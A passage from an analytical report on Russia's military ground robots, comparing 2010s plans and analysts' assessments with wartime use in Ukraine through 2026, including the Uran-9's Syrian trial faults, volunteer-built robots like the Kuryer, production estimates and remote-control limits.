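Allik and colleagues, writing for the ICDS, were less reassured. They pointed out that keeping the "trigger" in human hands, as Russian theorists wanted, could mean approving a whole mission, which the robot would then carry out alone. They thought Russia might give machines much more authority to kill than its theorists suggested, particularly in cities, because Russian forces wanted to fight at a pace that soldiers could not sustain and had persistently disregarded civilian casualties. Buildings also interfere with the radio link between a robot and its operator. This is probably the strongest reason, because a robot that loses its link has to either stop or act on its own.

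Marcinek and Han reached a similar conclusion in a different way. They found that the Russian military wanted robots more to replace soldiers than to assist them, and that Russian leaders might accept fully autonomous systems if these became technically feasible. Soldiers nearby can make decisions for a robot that assists a squad, but if the robot replaces the squad, either a remote operator has to make those decisions over a radio link or the robot has to make them itself.

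The analysts also differed on why Russia wanted robots. Allik and colleagues wrote that Western armies wanted to save soldiers' lives, while Russia wanted to be more effective in combat. This contrast seems too sharp, because Bendett counted saving soldiers' lives among the reasons for developing ground robots, and Russian officials had said the same since the mid-2010s. But the distinction does matter for autonomy, since remote control is enough to keep a soldier out of a minefield, while an army that wants to act faster than any operator can think has a reason to go beyond it.

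Nadibaidze judged Russia to be better at automated and remotely controlled weapons than at machine learning. If she was right, Russia's technical ability mattered more in the early 2020s than what its leaders were willing to permit.

### How good is the evidence?

All these analysts relied heavily on Russian open sources, which are hard to interpret because they mix plans, advertising and results. For example, Shoigu announced in May 2021, three years after his remark about serial production, that Russia had begun mass-producing robots that could fight autonomously. He did not say which robots he meant, and military experts debated which ones they were.

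The analysts knew the weaknesses of their sources. Edmonds and colleagues used many official documents for their chapter on government, but relied more on Russian news reports for their chapter on the military. They also warned that many people who speak and write about artificial intelligence do not necessarily understand it. Nadibaidze found it hard to assess capabilities and spending from media reports and manufacturers' information. In the introduction to the paper by Bendett and colleagues, Mathieu Boulègue wrote that with some Russian announcements "the message itself becomes the weapon", and called for close scrutiny of the claims. Even simple facts can be uncertain. Nadibaidze dates the Robotics Centre to 2012, two years before the government order that set it up.

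The analysts' agreement is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they read each other's work and share some sources. Allik and colleagues cite Bendett. Nadibaidze cites Thomas, Allik and colleagues, and both of the 2021 studies to which Bendett contributed. Many of the articles on ground robots in Thomas's survey come from a small group around P. A. Dul'nev and S. A. Sychev, and Dul'nev appears again in the RAND research.

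The open sources are most reliable on what Russian officers wanted and argued about, because articles in military journals are direct evidence of that. They are also fairly reliable on failures, since a Russian military journal has little reason to make up a report of 600 broken drones. Claims of success are less reliable, because before 2022 Russia had tested its robots mainly on ranges, in exercises and in low-intensity fighting, against opponents without sophisticated air defences.

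## How do Russia's military robots in 2026 compare with the plans?

Russia now uses ground robots widely in its war against Ukraine, but few of them are the machines the ministry was developing in the 2010s. Most are small, remotely controlled vehicles that carry supplies, wounded soldiers or explosives. Volunteers and private companies designed many of them after 2022.

### Before the full-scale invasion

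Officials reported their most impressive growth in aerial drones. In March 2018 Shoigu said the army had gone from 160 drones "a few years ago" to almost 1,800, according to Interfax's *Shoigu announces plans to begin serial production of combat robots in 2018* (2018). This fits Sergei Popov's earlier claim of ninefold growth, since nine times 160 is 1,440, but the figures don't measure how useful the drones were.

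Shoigu had less to report about ground robots. Mine-clearing machines were already in serial production, while armed robots were still in trials. The army was also still working out what armed robots were for. In December 2017, more than three years after the General Staff reportedly approved the Concept, the army tested one, the Nerekhta, partly to find "the combat robot's place in the Ground Forces structure".

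The best-known armed robot was the Uran-9, a tracked vehicle with a 30 mm cannon, a machine gun and anti-tank missiles. Its designers meant operators to control it from up to 3 km away. In April 2018 A. P. Anisimov of the ministry's 3rd Central Research Institute told a conference in St Petersburg how it had performed in Syria. Bendett (2018), in *Russian Ground Battlefield Robots*, and Defence Blog's *Syrian combat trials expose flaws in Russia’s unmanned mini-tank* list the main faults:

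- Among low buildings, operators could control the vehicle from only 300–500 metres away.
- They lost control of it 17 times for up to a minute, and twice for up to an hour and a half.
- The cannon fired late six times and failed completely once.
- The vehicle had to stop before firing the cannon, because its weapons and sights had no stabilisation.
- Its sensors could identify targets no more than 2 km away, and one optical system often gave false signals.
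- The rollers and suspension springs were unreliable.

The robot was meant to keep soldiers out of danger, but its short control range made them only a little safer. Rifles and mortars can still reach an operator 300 metres from the fighting.

Anisimov did not expect such robots to fight effectively for another 10 to 15 years. He thought that until then the army should use them against fixed, fortified positions, preferably for a single attack, alongside other troops and with repair crews nearby. Bendett thought that some faults were normal in a first trial but that so many at once pointed to deeper problems in Russia's development of armed robots.

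In October 2021 the Russian army's commander-in-chief, Oleg Salyukov, said that the Uran-9 and the Nerekhta would enter service in 2022, and that large-scale tests would help decide how many Uran-9s to buy, as Cranny-Evans (2021) reported for Janes. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. By April 2026 the Ukrainian think tank StateWatch had found no sign of either robot in the fighting there. *Russian Ground Robotic Systems in Russia's War against Ukraine* (2026), its report, still describes the Nerekhta as a research platform, 13 years after work on it began.

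### How the war changed development

Small aerial drones have made the front line too dangerous for ordinary vehicles. According to Burenok, normal transport can bring supplies no closer than 20 to 40 km from the line of contact. Beyond that, soldiers often have to carry the wounded by hand for a long time, under threat from the same drones. The army therefore needed an expendable machine that could carry loads over the last few kilometres.

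The heavy robots of the 2010s did not suit this job. In his 2024 article, Bendett noted that the ministry had tested them mostly in places where nobody was trying to destroy them. The ministry accepted that robots were expendable, but before the invasion it never clearly answered his earlier questions about protecting and recovering them. The experimental robot Marker reached eastern Ukraine in early 2023 for a trial organised by a volunteer group, but no results followed. According to StateWatch, Dmitry Rogozin, who promoted the machine, said in December 2024 that the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage.

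Engineers from Buryatia in Siberia developed one of the new robots, a tracked vehicle called the Kuryer ("Courier"), with the support of two pro-war bloggers. It carries up to 200 kg and can take a machine gun, a grenade launcher, mines or equipment for evacuating the wounded. The basic platform costs about a million roubles, or $11,000, while the ministry's older Platforma-M reportedly cost six million.

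The Kuryer's early results in combat were mixed. Footage from 29 March 2024 shows Ukrainian drones destroying several attacking Kuryers. In an account posted a month later, a Russian soldier said that Kuryers had surprised the defenders and caused casualties. Bendett thinks the footage and the account may come from the same battle. By 2026 StateWatch considered the Kuryer the most common Russian ground robot at the front.

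The state supported this work alongside volunteers. The People's Front, a pro-government movement, runs a "Kulibin Club" for inventors and small design bureaus. In late 2024 the Advanced Research Foundation agreed to give the club's projects up to 100 million roubles per company for work lasting one to six months. The Kuryer and another tracked robot, the Omich, received money this way, and an army engineering institute in Omsk helped develop them. The institutions of the 2010s still mattered, but they now backed designs that had started elsewhere and expected results within months.

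Among the new robots, the large savings come from simple platforms without expensive weapons. The larger Impuls costs about 25 million roubles with a full set of weapons and jamming equipment. StateWatch puts the Uran-9 at about 30 million, although elsewhere it says such machines cost millions of dollars, which is several times more.

### Models and production

StateWatch identified 32 models of Russian ground robot and could name the manufacturer of 29. The second number is not a count of models in serial production. The report's summary table has 31 entries, which break down as follows:

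| Production status in April 2026 | Entries | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Serial | 13 | Kuryer, Varan, Impuls, Omich |
| Small series | 5 | Uran-6, Uran-9, Prokhod-1 |
| Experimental or prototype | 7 | Marker, Nerekhta, Soratnik |
| Unknown | 6 | Depesha, Atom, Karakal |

Bendett lists 13 ground robots that the ministry tested before the invasion, and none is in full serial production. Three are made in small series, and two of those clear mines.

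These categories are approximate. StateWatch relied mainly on Russian media, social networks and company registers, and says it cannot guarantee complete accuracy. Its table lists the Platforma-M as experimental, but elsewhere it says serial deliveries began in 2014–2015. "Serial" can also mean that only a few machines were made. The table gives a quantity (more than 100) only for the Kuryer and the Impuls.

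Total production is harder to establish. Defence Minister Andrei Belousov said in April 2025 that troops had received several hundred ground robots in 2024 and would get "an order of magnitude more" in 2025, which would mean thousands. But a year later StateWatch described an industry that makes hundreds a year, compared with tens of thousands of aerial drones. Deliveries may have fallen short of Belousov's plan, or StateWatch may have missed many robots that soldiers built themselves, since Belousov also said that every group of forces had its own production.

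Russia depends on China for many robot parts, especially electric motors, batteries, cameras and communications equipment. The Kuryer's manufacturer, for example, has imported Chinese motors. Importing parts helps small firms build robots quickly but leaves them vulnerable if deliveries stop.

### Operators and radio links

Russian ground robots still depend on remote control. According to StateWatch, this weak autonomy is why the fighting has not become a "war of robots". The Kuryer's operator can be 3 to 10 km away, the Varan's 4 km, and the Atom's 3 km if nothing blocks the view. These stated ranges are a large improvement on the Uran-9's in Syria. But drones watch and attack an area reaching 10 to 15 km from the line of contact, so many operators probably still work inside it.

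The control link is the robots' most serious weakness, because jammers can easily block ordinary radio channels. In the Russian Defence Ministry's *ARMY 2024 Forum shows robotics adapted to real combat conditions* (2024), Colonel Vasiliy Yelistratov, who headed the ministry's directorate for artificial intelligence, said that remote-controlled systems were not effective enough under electronic warfare. He said developers were using artificial intelligence to make them autonomous.

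For now, developers mostly try to protect the link. Some robots trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block. Others use relay stations or a mesh network, in which several radios pass the signal along. According to internal Russian army documents cited by StateWatch, the American satellite service Starlink provides a stable connection, but tracks clog, batteries are weak, thermal cameras are very poor and some robots stand idle with broken parts.

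The main autonomous function in use is a response to a lost signal. The state newspaper *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* claims in its October article *"Iron Infantrymen"* (2026) that today's robots can return by themselves or continue along a preset route. StateWatch reports that the Impuls-M can return, and that a Moscow military college patented a robot in March 2026 that uses a neural network to do so. Dul'nev and his colleagues' 2019 classification treats following a set route as the behaviour of a programmed robot, the simplest type. Bendett says progress is slow partly because developers find it difficult to build training data and models for ground full of obstacles and enemy weapons.

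### What officials announced in 2026

Officials have recently made several statements about tactics, units and equipment, but these are claims or intentions, without figures that an outsider could check.

On 2 October Andrei Mordvichev, the commander-in-chief of the Ground Forces, told President Vladimir Putin that the troops had worked out "a whole tactic" for using robotic platforms. They were watching the Centre-2026 exercise at the Chebarkul range in the Urals. RIA Novosti's *Tactics for Using Robotic Platforms Developed in the Russian Armed Forces* (2026) gives no details of the tactic.

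Later that month Yunus-bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister, said that Russia should have uncrewed tank units and that it had tried out the idea at the same exercise. He claimed that the robotic vehicles drove, fired and hit targets as well as ordinary ones, according to Kommersant's *Russian Defence Ministry Plans to Create Uncrewed Tank Units* (2026). An exercise is not enough to confirm his claim. The Uran-9 took part in a large exercise, Zapad-2021, three years after its failures in Syria, but still did not appear in Ukraine.

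Anna Tsivilyova, another deputy minister, made the most specific promise in November, saying that by the end of 2026 casualty evacuation units "that use" ground robots would have all the equipment they need. The headline of RT's *Russian Troops to Be 100% Equipped with Evacuation Robots by the End of the Year* (2026) makes the promise sound broader than it is, because the ministry could keep it even if some evacuation units had no robots. Tsivilyova did not say how many units use them. She also said that in 2026 the ministry had added special evacuation units to the official structure of military formations, which could matter more in the long run than one year's deliveries.

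The first robots meant for evacuation reached the troops in late 2025, according to Zvezda's *Evacuation Units to Receive Ground Robots in Full by the End of 2026* (2026). That date probably refers to official deliveries, because StateWatch reports that one evacuation robot, the SEM-350, went into serial production in 2024.

The State Armament Programme for 2027–2036 also includes robots. The Kremlin listed "unmanned and robotic systems" among its top priorities, alongside nuclear forces, air defence and others, according to TASS's *Russia plans to widely use AI technologies in weapons systems* (2025). The Kremlin also promised to coordinate design work, purchases and test ranges. The 2025 programme did not coordinate research with purchases in its first years.

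TASS wrote in December 2025 that the parameters of the new state armament programme were ready for approval. But Izvestia's *Putin Held a Meeting of the Military-Industrial Commission* (2026) reports that Putin was still discussing a draft with the commission on 18 September 2026. According to RIA Novosti's *Putin Described the Focus of the New State Armament Programme* (2026), he said that drones would receive special attention. The 2018–2027 programme also made drones and combat robots a priority, so we cannot tell from his statement alone how many robots Russia will buy.

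### Burenok's list of unsolved problems

The military scientist Vasily Burenok wrote a year before these announcements, and his view of robots is both more ambitious and less satisfied. He wants Russia to robotize all types of land weapons. But he also lists basic research that it still has to do:

- decide which combat and support tasks robots should carry out
- make robots more autonomous and reduce the operator's role
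- move from using robots singly to using them in groups
- make them work together with conventional weapons
- improve their safety and reliability, and make them easier to manufacture

The first item repeats the most serious complaint Khripunov and colleagues made in 2015. Ten years later, and despite a major war, a leading specialist still thought Russia needed to settle what robots are for.

Burenok writes that nobody has yet used robots as a group for real combat tasks in unpredictable surroundings. By a group he means machines that share out the work and take over from one another when some are lost, so several operators each steering a robot towards the same trench would not count. He proposes a library of scenarios. Specialists would describe a typical battle as a series of episodes, simulate it, and then test it with real robots on ranges and in exercises. When a commander gave the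 robots a mission, their control system would look for the closest scenario, simulate different ways of carrying it out and choose the best.

Mordvichev's claim about tactics does not necessarily contradict this. The army may have good methods for delivering ammunition to a trench with one remotely controlled vehicle, but none for using a group of vehicles that plans its own actions.

Burenok's article raises doubts about uncrewed tank units. He argues that tanks can no longer storm defended positions, because missiles and drones destroy them, and that Russia is mostly adding remote control to existing tanks and armoured vehicles. Removing the crew saves lives when a tank is hit, but doesn't make it harder to hit. He therefore calls for new designs that are harder to see and better protected.

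### The plans and the results

Russia has made the clearest progress towards its aim of keeping people out of danger. Its robots now regularly make supply runs that soldiers would otherwise have to make. No public figure shows how many lives this has saved. In July 2026 Tsivilyova said that the army was evacuating the wounded faster, but she credited robots together with better staffing, protected vehicles and other measures, according to *Rossiyskaya Gazeta*'s *Evacuation Time Shortened in the Special Operation Zone* (2026). Outsiders therefore cannot test the 2019 estimate of how far robots would cut casualties.

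It is also unclear how much of the supply work robots do. In October *Rossiyskaya Gazeta* claimed they did up to 90% of it on some sectors of the front. StateWatch puts their share of all logistics at about 0.2%, but takes that figure from another publication and does not make clear which army it describes. Both figures could be right, since robots may carry most supplies on a few very dangerous routes while trucks carry almost everything further back.

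Mine clearance, which Sergei Popov used as an example, has been a more limited success. The Uran-6 cleared more than 80,000 square metres of farmland in Chechnya and Ingushetia in 2014, and Russia later used it in Syria and Ukraine. However, Bendett found that in Ukraine the army sent it in only after removing ground and air threats. This protects sappers from mines, but Popov described a breach under enemy fire. The Prokhod-1, a heavier machine on a tank chassis, suits that task better. StateWatch reports that Russia uses the Prokhod-1 in Ukraine but makes it only in small numbers.

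Russia may have moved backwards on common standards. At least 20 companies now make ground robots. Many of their platforms accept different modules, as Popov had wanted, and several can carry the same existing weapons, such as the Kornet anti-tank missile. But the robots differ in chassis, control equipment and radio links, so a unit with three models may need three sets of spare parts and three kinds of operator training. There is no public measure of how many robots meet a common military standard.

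The ministry has made some progress on tactics, if Mordvichev's statement is accurate. The war has given Russian troops far more experience than the trials of the 2010s could, and the new evacuation units give some robots a permanent place in the army. However, troops received the machines first and then learned how to use them in battle, which is the reverse of the order a concept of use implies.

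Whether Russia met its target of making 30% of its military equipment robotic by 2025 depends on what counts as equipment. If every small aerial drone counts, the share could be well above 30%. If only ground vehicles count, a few hundred or even a few thousand robots a year would probably leave Russia far below the target. There is no known official figure for the share Russia reached.

It is also uncertain whether the Concept still guides any of this. Its title covers the period to 2030, so it would not have expired, whereas the 2025 programme has reached its final year. StateWatch mentions the Concept only as one of the ministry's programmes from before 2022 and does not say whether it is still in force. Burenok does not mention it. He calls for a new concept for developing conventional weapons and for changes to the related planning documents, but that concept would cover much more than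 robots and would not necessarily replace the one from 2014.
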